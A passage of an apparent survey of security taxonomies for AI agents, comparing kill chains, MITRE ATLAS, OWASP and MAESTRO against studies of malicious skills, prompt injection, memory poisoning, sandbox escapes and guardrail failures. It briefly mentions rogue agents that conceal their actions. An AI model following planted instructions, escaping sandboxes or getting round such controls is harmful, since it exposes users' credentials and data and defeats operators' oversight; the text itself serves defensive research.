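A skill is an add-on for an agent that contains instructions in ordinary language and often some scripts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched for malicious skills among 98,380 that they collected from two community registries in January 2026. The malicious skills they found were publicly available, which makes them better evidence of what attackers do than a researcher's demonstration.

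Liu and colleagues defined 14 patterns of suspicious behaviour, such as collecting passwords, and sorted them into six phases adapted from ATT&CK. They scanned every skill for these patterns, using a language model to help with the written instructions, and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials, and 762 triggered a warning sign, such as a connection to an undocumented server. Two authors reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries have since removed them all.

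| Phase | Examples of behaviour | Skills | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Searching the file system for keys and settings | 12 | 7.6% |
| Credential access | Collecting keys, tokens and passwords | 107 | 68.2% |
| Execution | Downloading and running outside code | 118 | 75.2% |
| Defense evasion | Obfuscated code, hidden instructions | 25 | 15.9% |
| Exfiltration | Sending data to an outside server | 90 | 57.3% |
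| Impact | Overriding instructions, changing the agent's behaviour | 109 | 69.4% |

The median skill reached three of the six phases. Fifty skills reached four or more, and one reached all six. Liu and colleagues suggest that reconnaissance and evasion are less common because a skill already runs with the user's permissions.

A single publisher released 85 of the 157 skills (54%). These skills imitate 85 different brands and share 26 identical lines of text. All but two of them both collect credentials and run outside code, while only 5 of the other 72 skills do both. Liu and colleagues describe execution together with credential access as the typical attack and find it in 89 skills, but at least 83 of those belong to this publisher. Of the other 72 skills, at most 24 (33%) reach credential access and at most 35 (49%) reach execution. The percentages in the table therefore reflect one large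 campaign as much as attackers in general.

Liu and colleagues also find that 110 skills run outside code without overriding the agent's instructions, 16 override the instructions without running outside code, and only eight do both. This suggests that the two techniques are often alternatives rather than consecutive steps. An attacker whose code is already running on the user's machine has little need to take over the model as well. But the large publisher probably accounts for part of this pattern, and some skills that run outside code also manipulate the agent in subtler ways.

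The results also depend on which phases are used and how they are defined. One skill for making presentations connects to the attacker's machine every 30 seconds. ATT&CK would probably class this as command and control, and perhaps as persistence, but neither is among the six phases. Liu and colleagues also found undocumented behaviour in 115 of the skills (73%), but 25 count towards defense evasion because that phase covers only obfuscated code and hidden instructions. If it included undocumented behaviour, evasion would be one of the most common phases instead of one of the rarest.

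The search could find only skills that matched one of the patterns, so every confirmed skill had to fit at least one phase. It also missed skills that stayed inactive during the test, which lasted at most 60 seconds. Researchers checked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found dormant triggers in 93% of them. If many of those triggers are malicious, the true number of malicious skills is far higher than 157, and the missing ones may reach different phases.

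The study shows which skills attackers built and what those skills did in a container. It doesn't record what happened to people who installed them, or the order in which an attack went through the phases.

### Steps that are possible

A security advisory is a notice that a product has a flaw. It shows that an attacker could take some step, but not that anyone has. Suwansathit and colleagues counted the advisories for each part of OpenClaw twice, in February and April 2026.

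| Attack surface | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 |
| Channel input | 35 | 119 |
| Rules on commands | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Context window | 5 | 11 |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 |
| Model provider | 0 | 2 |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

The advisory counts depend heavily on where researchers looked. The first 73 advisories came from one coordinated audit. The rules on commands had the most advisories in February but ranked third by April, after many more people had examined the product.

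OpenClaw's separate code for each chat platform also raised the number of advisories, because the same mistake was repeated across platforms. Of the 35 channel advisories in the February count, 13 involve identifying a sender by a name that the sender can change.

These counts also can't be converted into counts of stages, because Suwansathit and colleagues assign stages to whole surfaces rather than single advisories. In April, 307 of the 470 advisories concerned surfaces that they mark for privilege escalation, but some of those flaws may not let an attacker escalate privileges. They also mark one of these surfaces, the gateway, for execution and credential access, and any one of its 121 flaws might allow only one of the three.

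Only 11 advisories concern the context window, even though Suwansathit and colleagues consider context manipulation the defining stage of attacks on agents. The low number probably reflects how advisories work rather than what attackers do. A developer can fix a missing password check, but no patch can stop a language model from ever following planted instructions.

Pasquini and colleagues attacked 12 open-source agents that perform penetration tests, after turning on the agents' optional sandboxes and guardrails.

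| Outcome | Systems out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Running code on the worker | 12 |
| Using the worker against any target, despite guardrails | 12 |
| Stealing secrets | 11 |
| Persistence through altered code or settings | 10 |
| Getting out to the operator's machine | 10 |

The researchers measured how reliably the first step works. They rebuilt the agents from 10 of the systems in a shared test framework and ran each with six models against three decoy targets. The attack succeeded in 176 of 180 runs (97.8%). The other four failed only because the model refused to start a penetration test. For the later steps, the table records whether the researchers found a way to carry them out, not how often it succeeded.

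Seven of the systems had guardrails meant to limit what the agent could do. The guardrails failed because they checked the commands the model requested, not what the worker did. An attacker with code running on the worker could send commands there directly.

The researchers broke out of a sandbox in seven of the nine systems that had one. The other three systems had no sandbox, so the figure of ten out of 12 overstates how often a breakout was needed. The study is also inconsistent about how many escapes gave full control. Pasquini and colleagues write that they could run code on the operator's machine in eight systems, but their table appears to list nine, with only network access in the tenth.

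This study has the best evidence on order, because some steps clearly depend on others. An attacker has to control the worker before breaking out of it. But in RedAmon, one of the 12 systems, an attacker could skip the earlier privilege escalation stage and reach persistence by changing files that the worker shared with the operator's machine. It is also hard to tell from the results whether persistence or sandbox escape comes first, because the same 10 systems allowed both and an attacker who controls the operator's machine can easily keep that access.

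### What attackers try on an exposed server

For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built a honeypot (a fake system meant to attract attackers) that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. They ran four copies on the open internet for 84 days, from June 29 to September 20, 2026, and logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses.

In about 79% of the interactions, visitors only asked for information, such as which models the server had. Another 19% were requests to a model, and most of those were trivial, such as doing simple sums or repeating a word, probably to check that the model worked. Some of this traffic came from legitimate services that scan the whole internet, so not all of it was hostile.

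The remaining 1.4% were attempts to manage the models on the server, and they included clearer signs of attack. In 55 requests to download a model, the sender gave a file's location instead of a model's name, sometimes for a file that holds cloud credentials or private keys. Other requests were attempts to install cryptocurrency-mining software. In 27 requests, the sender tried to plant instructions telling the model to ask its users for Bitcoin. Some visitors also offered the model tools for reading and writing files, which Elzer and colleagues interpret as attempts to use it as an agent.

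Elzer and colleagues assign this behaviour to 14 of the 16 tactics in ATLAS, but they count some of it under more than one tactic. Unauthenticated use of the server counts as both Initial Access and AI Model Access. The attempts to install mining software count as Execution and also as Command and Control, because the software would have contacted a mining network. The honeypot had no real model and didn't run anything it received, so for most tactics the mapping covers what visitors attempted rather than what they achieved.

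The two blank tactics are Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. Elzer and colleagues observed no attempts at either, but they explain that the honeypot limited the first and didn't cover the second. There were no working credentials to use and no other systems to move to. The blanks therefore don't show that attackers avoid these tactics.

We can also learn only a little about agents from the honeypot, because it imitated a server for models and had no mailbox, memory or user whose permissions an attacker could use. Its logs would never show an attacker who plants instructions in a web page and waits for someone's assistant to read it.

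### Who chose the cases and who coded them

The studies use different kinds of attack, and in most studies the people who assigned attacks to stages had also written or adapted those stages.

| Study | Source of the attacks | Who defined the stages | Who assigned them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodt and colleagues | Mostly researchers and security companies | The authors | The authors |
| Liu and colleagues | Publishers of malicious skills | The authors, from ATT&CK | The authors |
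| Suwansathit and colleagues | Mostly people who reported flaws | The authors, mostly from ATT&CK | The authors |
| Pasquini and colleagues | The authors | The authors | The authors |
| Elzer and colleagues | Strangers on the internet | MITRE | The authors |

Pasquini and colleagues derived their chain from the attacks they carried out on these 12 systems, so it was bound to fit those systems. Testing it would require a different set of agents.

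The promptware cases come from a small group of people. According to the paper's reference list, the security researcher Johann Rehberger is behind 12 of the 36. Ben Nassi, who helped create the chain, also co-wrote three of the studies in the table. All three reach five stages, making up a third of the five-stage cases, and one is the only case of reconnaissance. This overlap isn't improper, since he has worked on such attacks for years, but his idea of a full attack has probably influenced both the chain and some of the evidence for it.

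Longer chains may also reflect what researchers choose to show. By 2025 another plain prompt injection was hardly news, while one that survived in memory or spread to other users was worth a conference talk. Rehberger presented two of the December 2025 cases, including the five-stage worm AgentHopper, at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference. Criminals have no such reason to add stages. The clearest financial loss in the table needed only three. In November 2024, on the 482nd attempt, someone talked an AI agent called Freysa into paying out about $47,000. (Even that was a public game in which people were invited to try.)

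A simpler explanation for the longer chains is that the products changed. Assistants gained memory, more tools and access to other applications, so an attack could last and spread in ways that weren't possible in early 2023. Both explanations are probably partly true. Working out how much each contributes would require a good sample of attacks by criminals, coded in the same way. The malicious skills can't serve as that sample yet, because covering three of Liu and colleagues' six phases isn't comparable with covering four of Brodt and colleagues' seven stages.

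It also matters whether different people would assign the same stages to the same attack. In the study by Liu and colleagues, two of the researchers independently sorted the 632 harmful features found in the skills into the patterns, and their agreement was very high (Cohen's kappa of 0.91). Each pattern belongs to exactly one phase, so they must have agreed closely on the phases too. The study also reports a kappa of 0.89 and 94.5% agreement on which skills were malicious. However, 94.5% agreement on 762 skills would leave about 42 disagreements, and the study mentions only nine, so the percentage may refer to a smaller set.

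However, the two coders had also written the patterns. Their agreement shows that people who share an understanding of the definitions can apply them consistently, but outsiders who have only the written definitions might be much less consistent. A stronger test would give the original reports of Brodt and colleagues' 36 attacks to several analysts who had no part in designing the chain, then check how well they agree, especially in the columns for privilege escalation and persistence.

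## What are these taxonomies good for in security practice?

Security teams use taxonomies to look for threats before they deploy an agent, plan tests, decide where to put detection and controls, and write incident reports that others can compare. A taxonomy can be useful for this work even if two analysts would sometimes label the same attack differently. Each use involves splitting an attack into steps and giving each step a standard name, as MITRE did for four attacks on OpenClaw in early 2026.

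### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

MITRE (2026) published its OpenClaw report on February 9, six days after the latest attack in it.

| Date | Way in | What happened next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 25 | Control interfaces that owners had left open to the internet | A researcher read logins from the configuration file and told the agent through its chat interface to use its skills | Full control of the agent's container |
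| January 26 | A skill with a hidden malicious prompt on a public registry | The prompt led to code running on the user's system | The ability to steal credentials and data |
| February 1 | A link to a malicious web page | The page connected to OpenClaw's local gateway and changed the agent's configuration | Commands running on the host machine |
| February 3 | A web page with hidden instructions | The model called an unrestricted tool, and the resulting script planted instructions in future system prompts | Continuing remote control |

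MITRE matched the steps of each attack to ATLAS techniques, published each attack as a case study, and drew the paths in one graph. It then looked for recurring techniques and found direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such techniques "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on".

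That description is too strong, because a chokepoint is a step that every path to the attacker's goal has to pass through, and a common technique may not be one. According to MITRE's summaries, the February 1 attack needed no prompt injection, so a perfect defence against injection would not have stopped it. On January 25, the researcher could read the logins without injecting anything. Researchers carried out all four attacks, so the attacks are weak evidence of what criminals rely on.

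The report also lists mitigations for each technique, but for three of them (malicious links, escape to the host and changes to the agent's configuration) it lists only "Still Under Investigation". So MITRE had found that configuration changes were common in these attacks but did not yet have a control to recommend against them.

### Threat modelling before deployment

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how, and how much harm the attack would cause. A team can use a matrix as a checklist, going through the tactics and asking what in its own product would let an attacker achieve each one. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) suggests using ATLAS this way because it finds that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or treat security as a box-ticking exercise.

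OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, written by the product's developers and users, sorts 22 threats under ATLAS tactics, rates 13 of them for likelihood and impact, and describes three attack chains. In one chain, an attacker publishes a malicious skill, gets it past the registry's moderation and collects the user's credentials. The registry scans skills before publication, but installed skills run with the agent's privileges, without a sandbox. A sandbox for skills is therefore one of the two most urgent recommendations, and it addresses the first and last steps of that chain.

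Comparing this threat model with MITRE's investigation reveals some possible gaps. The threat model has no heading for Privilege Escalation, where MITRE puts the sandbox escape of February 1. This may only be a difference in classification, since the threat model does cover attackers who bypass command approval. Its treatment of configuration changes is more worrying, because it puts configuration integrity checks in its least urgent group of recommendations and does not rate the threat they address.

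The taxonomy doesn't supply the risk ratings, either. OpenClaw's threat model rates both credential harvesting and unauthorised commands as medium likelihood and critical impact, but it rates the overall risk as critical for credential harvesting and high for unauthorised commands.

In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) use a more systematic method that starts from the damage an attack could cause. The team lists its assets and the harms it most wants to avoid, then draws an attack tree for each harm. The harm is at the root, and below it are the objectives an attacker must achieve, the techniques for each objective, and the specific routes the product offers for each technique. Catalogues such as ATLAS supply the techniques, and a diagram of how data moves through the product shows which routes exist.

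The attacker needs every objective but only one route to each, so the likelihood of the harm is

*L* = min over objectives (max over routes to that objective)

The risk is this likelihood multiplied by the impact, with low, moderate and high counting as 1, 2 and 3.

In the main example, a developer who runs a booking website uses OpenClaw to answer customers' emails. A malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions to steal other customers' data. The attacker's two objectives are to manipulate the model and to get the data out.

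| Controls | Manipulating the model | Getting data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | High | Very high (9) |
| Sandbox without network access | High | High | Very high (9) |
| The sandbox, a list of permitted email recipients, and removal of suspicious links from replies | High | Low | Moderate (3) |

The sandbox alone makes no difference because the agent's messaging tool runs outside it. The agent can still email the data, or put it in an image link that the developer's Telegram app opens automatically. The model remains easy to manipulate in every row because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

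Experts assign the ratings by judgement. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may underestimate the risk when several moderately likely routes interact, and that the tree can omit techniques that the analyst does not know about and the catalogues do not list. The team also has to check the product's settings, because Van hamme and colleagues describe OpenClaw's sandbox as off by default, while OpenClaw's threat model describes it as on.

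One of their scenarios has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and the agent writes a database command that cancels the paid ones too. Someone working from a list of attackers' techniques is unlikely to think of this. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers the risk from high (6) to moderate (3), but then the agent can't cancel the unpaid bookings either.

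### Planning red-team tests

In a red-team test, people imitate attackers to find out whether the defences work. A taxonomy lists techniques they can try, and a kill chain or attack flow shows how to combine them. Testing that reproduces the known behaviour of attackers is called threat emulation.

MITRE's main work on threat emulation for AI is part of Secure AI, a joint project of ATLAS and MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with member companies. One goal of the Center's *Secure AI v2* (2025) is to model threats through "structured playbooks", written procedures for carrying out a test. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the project has since produced guidance and a structure for these playbooks. The first scenarios are prompt injections against organisations' chatbots. The supporting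 code uses Ansible, a tool that sets up computer systems from a script, so testers can change the model and run the same attack again.

In May 2026, the public release of this code was still only planned, as were plugins for Caldera, MITRE's software for automating threat emulation. MITRE had released two Caldera plugins for attacks on AI systems, Arsenal and Almanac, in early 2023.

The chatbot scenarios are a reasonable start, but prompt injection is only the beginning of most attacks on agents. If a test always starts there and the first control stops the attack, the testers learn nothing about the later controls. They can avoid this by starting some tests partway through the chain. For example, they can put a malicious instruction directly into the agent's memory and see whether the agent acts on it in the next session, as in the February 3 case. Based on the February 1 case, they can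 also check whether a web page can change the setting that makes the agent ask for confirmation.

Testers also need to repeat each attack, because a model's output varies. If an injection works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that ten attempts will all fail, and testers may then wrongly conclude that the agent is safe. They would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

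Automation makes this much repetition practical. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) proposes automated tests during an application's build stage. The tests check how well one ATLAS mitigation, written guidelines for the model, works against prompt injection. Developers could rerun such tests whenever they change the model or the guidelines.

### Placing detection and controls

Brodt and colleagues sort 21 kinds of defence by the stage of the promptware chain they act on.

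| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Initial access | Filtering incoming text; fixing the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text; processing instructions and data separately |
| Privilege escalation | Safety training; random changes to the input; requiring several models to agree; marking off untrusted text; fixed input formats |
| Reconnaissance | None |
| Persistence | Separate searches for safety-critical instructions and other documents; user approval before the agent saves a memory; regular resets; cleaning stored documents |
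| Command and control | Three defences that also serve other stages, including filters on incoming text |
| Lateral movement | Detecting text that copies itself; giving the agent only the tools that the current step needs; a barrier between the model and sensitive data |
| Actions on objective | Checking actions against the authorised goal; fixed policies; sandboxes; canary tokens; monitoring for unusual behaviour; limiting the data the agent sees; user approval |

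Canary tokens are unique strings that a company hides in sensitive data. If one turns up in the agent's output, the company knows the agent has accessed the data, although the data may already have leaked.

Brodt and colleagues also rate each defence for how much it interferes with the application and how hard it is to install and maintain. They conclude that strong prevention always makes the application noticeably less useful. In their ratings, this is true of sandboxes and of separating instructions from data, but fixed policies can reduce usefulness very little, depending on how strict they are.

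"Prevention" may overstate what some of these defences do. CaMeL, which Brodt and colleagues give as an example, failed to stop Ji and colleagues' front-door attack.

Their main advice is to assume that initial access will succeed and to break the chain later. The booking example supports this, since the risk fell from 9 to 3 even though the model became no better at resisting injection. But the defences don't match this advice well, since eight of the 21 belong to the first two stages. In their Lawfare essay, Brodt and colleagues recommend constraining reconnaissance, yet the research paper lists no defence for that stage. Giving the agent fewer tools would probably help, because an attacker would have less to find through the injected prompt.

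The advice to limit privilege escalation is also less useful than it sounds. The promptware chain uses the term for jailbreaks, so most defences at this stage are meant to make the model better at resisting malicious text. A team that assumes the model will accept an injected instruction shouldn't rely on the same model to refuse to carry it out. Placing the important controls where the agent saves a memory, contacts an outside address or calls a tool is safer.

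Those are also good places for detection, because such actions leave records that software outside the model can check. MITRE's OpenClaw report lists its only logging measure next to the poisoning of memory and conversations. Logging configuration changes would also have been useful, since the February 1 attack changed the configuration.

### When layers fail together

An attack has to get past every layer of defence, but how much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. Suppose an agent has four controls, each of which stops 70% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.3 to the fourth power, or about 0.8%, of attacks get through. If all four fail on the same inputs, 30% get through, and the last three controls add no protection.

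Real defences are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a share *s* of attacks beats every control for some common reason, and the controls work independently against the rest. If each control still stops 70% of all attacks, the share that gets through is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × ((0.3 − *s*) / (1 − *s*))⁴

| Attacks that beat every control for a common reason | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% |
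| 2% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 10.2% |
| 30% | 30% |

A team that tests each control separately will measure 70% in all four rows. To find out which row applies, it has to run the same attacks against every control and compare the failures. Adding more controls with the same weakness doesn't help much. In the 10% row, a fifth control would lower the total only from 10.2% to about 10.0%.

Even a 0.8% success rate may be too high if the attacker can keep trying. Over a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 56%.

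Several common defences for agents share a point of failure:

- The same kind of model: filters that use a language model, safety training, and agreement among several models can all fail if one text misleads every model involved. Brodt and colleagues warn of correlated failures when several models have to agree, but they give no measurements.
- The same settings: according to MITRE, an attacker who can change OpenClaw's configuration can turn off user confirmation and also get commands to run outside the sandbox.
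- The same person: user approval may protect both the agent's memory and its most damaging actions, but someone who approves every request without reading it weakens both protections.

A matrix can make one defense look like several. MITRE's report recommends "Generative AI Guardrails" against techniques under five tactics, from Initial Access to Impact. A team that installs one filter could mark all five columns of the matrix as protected and think it has five layers of defense.

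Controls outside the model are more likely to fail independently of it. An email that deceives the model has no effect on a list of permitted recipients, as long as the agent can't edit the list. But multiplying success rates works only if an attack has to get past the controls one after another. In the booking example, the sandbox and the list of recipients block different ways of getting data out. An attacker who sends the data by email never has to get past the sandbox, so multiplying the rates would be a mistake.

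### Incident reports that others can compare

Secure AI started as a way to share incidents. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) says its purpose is to communicate new vulnerabilities quickly. MITRE also runs a database where organisations can report AI incidents.

Such reports are more informative when they list standard steps than when they use only a general label like "agent hijacking". The attacks of February 1 and February 3 both began with a malicious web page and ended with the attacker running commands through OpenClaw. But the first changed the configuration through the gateway, while the second manipulated the model. Fixing the gateway would not have stopped the second attack, and a reader can see this only if the reports include the steps in between.

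Software can also compare the steps if the reports use a common format. *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* records the February 3 case in Attack Flow, a machine-readable format for sequences of attack steps. The file includes the date, the target and HiddenLayer, the security company that carried out the demonstration.

The OpenClaw cases also show that, besides naming techniques, a report should separate what happened from what could have happened and give the order of events clearly. In the January 26 case, MITRE writes that the code "could then be used" to steal credentials, so a reader shouldn't count it as a theft. The order matters to anyone deciding which step to block, but MITRE's summary of the February 1 attack puts the configuration change before the compromise in one sentence and after it in another.

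Finally, a report should give the product's version, each technique's identifier and the catalogue release. MITRE's February report used the name "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application". The July release of ATLAS has "Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application", which seems to be the same technique under a new name.

### What a ranked list and a layer model offer instead

Teams often use a ranked list of risks to decide what to deal with first. OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of common flaws in web applications, released one for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the ten entries and names an incident for six of them.

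| Entry | Risk | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | – |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure communication between agents | – |
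| ASI08 | Cascading failures | – |
| ASI09 | Exploitation of people's trust in agents | – |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | Replit |

OWASP presents its list of ten risks as a starting point, and the list is short enough for a developer to read in full. Unlike kill chains, it also covers harm without an attacker, such as an agent that conceals what it is doing. Sotiropoulos and colleagues don't explain how OWASP decided on the order, so a team shouldn't read much into the difference between fourth and sixth place. The team still has to work out which risks matter most in its own product.

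The list doesn't show how one risk leads to another, either. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives an example in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse and then to cascading failures. Anyone who wants to trace such a sequence with the list has to add the order themselves, which more or less means drawing an attack flow.

MAESTRO is a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, for identifying what could go wrong in each layer of an agent system. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* with seven layers, from the underlying model and its data to the wider system of agents and users. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, applies it to a flight-booking agent. One threat in the model layer is that the agent runs out of computing resources and can't meet demand.

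A company can use the layers to assign responsibility, because different teams often look after the model, the data and the servers. But the number of layers depends on how one divides the system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released in June for open review, has ten layers in three groups. Some layers, such as identity management and monitoring, run across the others.

The table gives one plausible way to apply the three approaches to the February 3 attack, using MAESTRO's original layers.

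| Step | Stage | OWASP entry | MAESTRO layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the web page and follows its instructions | Initial access | Agent goal hijack | Foundation models |
| The agent runs the attacker's script | Execution | Unexpected code execution | Agent frameworks |
| The script plants instructions in future system prompts | Persistence | Memory and context poisoning | Data operations |
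| The agent receives new commands from a remote server | Command and control | No close match | Deployment infrastructure |

Only the stage column shows that blocking the script would also have prevented the two steps after it. The team can use the OWASP column to see which of its problems appear on a widely used list of serious risks, and the MAESTRO column to get an idea of whom to ask for a fix. A company could reasonably use the OWASP list to choose which attacks to study, draw the steps of each one, and then use the MAESTRO layers to find someone responsible for every control.

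## Where do these taxonomies mislead?

Taxonomies mislead mostly when people use them to do more than describe attacks, for example to score a product or predict an attacker's next step. The best evidence comes from ordinary computer security, where companies have used ATT&CK for about a decade.

### Coverage as a score

Coverage is the share of a matrix's techniques for which a defender has a test, a detection rule or a control. It is tempting to use because anyone can compare it across products. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) tests whether coverage is a sound measure of security. It cites a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge their deployed products, and it identifies 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in advertising.

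They collected the detection rules from three commercial products for detecting attacks on companies' computers, and from Sigma, a public collection with many contributors. A detection rule is a search query, such as one for uses of a Windows utility to clear a computer's logs. The vendors label nearly every rule with one or more ATT&CK techniques. The rules date from October 2022, when ATT&CK had 191 techniques.

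| Rule set | Labelled rules | Techniques with at least one rule | Coverage | Coverage from high-risk rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | no risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | not given |

The last column matters because analysts tend to deal with high-risk alerts first. About half of the coverage for Splunk and Elastic comes from rules that the vendors rate as low or medium risk. Carbon Black rates severity instead, and its coverage falls only to 46% when counting just high-severity rules.

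A technique also counts as covered whether it has one rule or a hundred. Carbon Black has 142 rules for one technique, running malicious code through trusted Windows programs, while roughly a tenth of all techniques have only one rule. A single rule can also count toward several techniques. One Splunk rule is labeled with six techniques across five tactics.

A low coverage score may reflect good judgement. None of the three commercial products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, so three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of them to find out why. For 21 of them, the suggested detection method doesn't work well, and MITRE itself warns of this in 14 cases. Another 13 involve systems these products don't monitor, and 8 take place on other people's platforms, such as social media. Writing rules for all 53 would raise a vendor's score, but it would probably also cause many false alarms.

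The differences between columns support the same conclusion. All three products cover 11 of the 13 Privilege Escalation techniques, but they have no Reconnaissance technique in common, mostly because reconnaissance such as reading a company's website leaves no trace on its employees' laptops.

MITRE can fairly call this a misuse of ATT&CK, because it tells users in its guidelines not to treat the techniques as a checklist. But the misuse is common. A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers read 90% coverage as "90% secure". Virkud and colleagues consider catalogues of defences, such as MITRE's D3FEND, a better basis for judging an organisation's preparedness, though even those can't show which of two products with the same feature works better.

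### Different labels for the same threat

Virkud and colleagues checked whether products that cover the same technique mean the same thing by it, as a buyer might expect. They searched the rule descriptions for named threats, such as a piece of malware, a hacking group or a known software flaw, and found 37 that at least two of the commercial products mention.

For 19 of the 37 threats, no two products shared any technique labels, and the products agreed completely on only one threat. Overall, they agreed on 37 of 296 labels (12.5%). For the nine threats that all three products mention, all three agreed on 4 of 141 labels.

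These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. A hacking group uses many methods, and each vendor may have written rules for different ones. For the group FIN7, the three products apply 14 technique labels between them without any overlap, and all 14 could be correct.

Cases where products detect the same behaviour are better evidence. Elastic and Splunk have almost identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses, but Elastic files its rule under Command and Control and Splunk files its rule under Exfiltration. An analyst might therefore conclude that the attacker wanted to control the machine or to steal data from it, depending on which product the company had bought. Similarly, two labels fit a flaw that gives Linux users higher permissions. Carbon Black uses "Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism", while the other two products use "Exploitation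 for Privilege Escalation".

One MITRE staff member argued that the inconsistent labeling may not be a problem and that a diversity of labels could be good. Virkud and colleagues partly agree, because an experienced analyst can make sense of an alert with either label. The inconsistency is a problem for scores, though, because they add up labels that don't mean the same thing.

Much of this probably carries over to agents. ATLAS techniques are also much broader than the specific acts a control can stop, and some overlap, as with the poisoned support ticket that fits two of them. A box marked "covered" is even less informative for agents, because a guardrail may catch an injection in one form and miss it in another, whereas a rule about a Windows program gives the same result whenever the same event occurs.

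The size of the problem for agents is unknown. Virkud and colleagues didn't study ATLAS or any product for AI agents, and their data is four years old. A fairly simple direct test would be to run the same recorded attacks through several vendors' products and compare the labels on the alerts.

### One technique, many kinds of prompt injection

ATLAS divides prompt injection into three sub-techniques: direct, indirect and triggered. According to *SoK*, all three describe how the malicious text reaches the model, not how the attacker words it. A team can therefore mark indirect injection as tested after trying one hidden instruction on one web page, even though a differently worded instruction on the same page might succeed.

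*SoK* proposes a separate taxonomy, PIAtlas, which is not a MITRE project. It has six classes, each based on a part of a text that an attacker can change while asking for the same thing. The classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

The table shows how often each class occurs in two sets of attack texts. The first has 4,663 templates from 13 public benchmarks. The second has 4,000 texts sampled from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. One text can belong to several classes.

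| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for example by imitating the format of a system message | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text, for example by encoding it | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as a claim of authority | 29% | 67% |
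| Scenario framing | The situation, such as a role or a fictional world | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer, for example by forbidding a refusal | 8% | 12% |

The contestants relied heavily on obfuscation, which is rare in the benchmarks. Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on InjecAgent, which covers two of the six classes, and AgentDojo, which covers four. Neither benchmark includes scenario framing. These gaps matter less for SEAgent, whose rules don't depend on an attack's wording, than for a filter or a model trained to resist injections.

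ATLAS would not reveal such a gap. In its August 2026 release, only three named techniques concern how the text is written: delaying an instruction, forging a retrieved document, and obfuscation. Role-play and several other methods are only listed inside the entry for jailbreaks, so they have no identifiers to cite in an incident report. Neither the taxonomy from NIST, the United States standards institute, nor OWASP's entry on prompt injection has a category for structural spoofing, even though three quarters of the contest texts use it.

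The percentages are uncertain because a language model assigned the labels, and one of the two authors checked 300 of them. Correcting for the errors found in that check lowers obfuscation in the contest from 69% to 63% and social engineering from 67% to 59%. The contrast with the benchmarks remains, but it is based on a single contest about email. Only about 2% of the submissions to that contest and a similar one succeeded, so the percentages measure which techniques people tried, not which ones work.

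ATLAS's approach is also defensible. *SoK* examines 13 publicly disclosed attacks and finds that none combines more than three classes. In many of them, the ingenious part is the delivery, such as a comment that human reviewers can't see, and ATLAS classifies delivery.

Finer categories are also harder to apply. The model and the human checker chose exactly the same classes for 87% of the texts, but the same techniques for only 56%. Splitting prompt injection into dozens of entries would therefore make incident reports more precise but less consistent. It seems more sensible to use ATLAS to decide which inputs need protection and PIAtlas to choose varied attacks for testing them.

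### Attacks without separate stages

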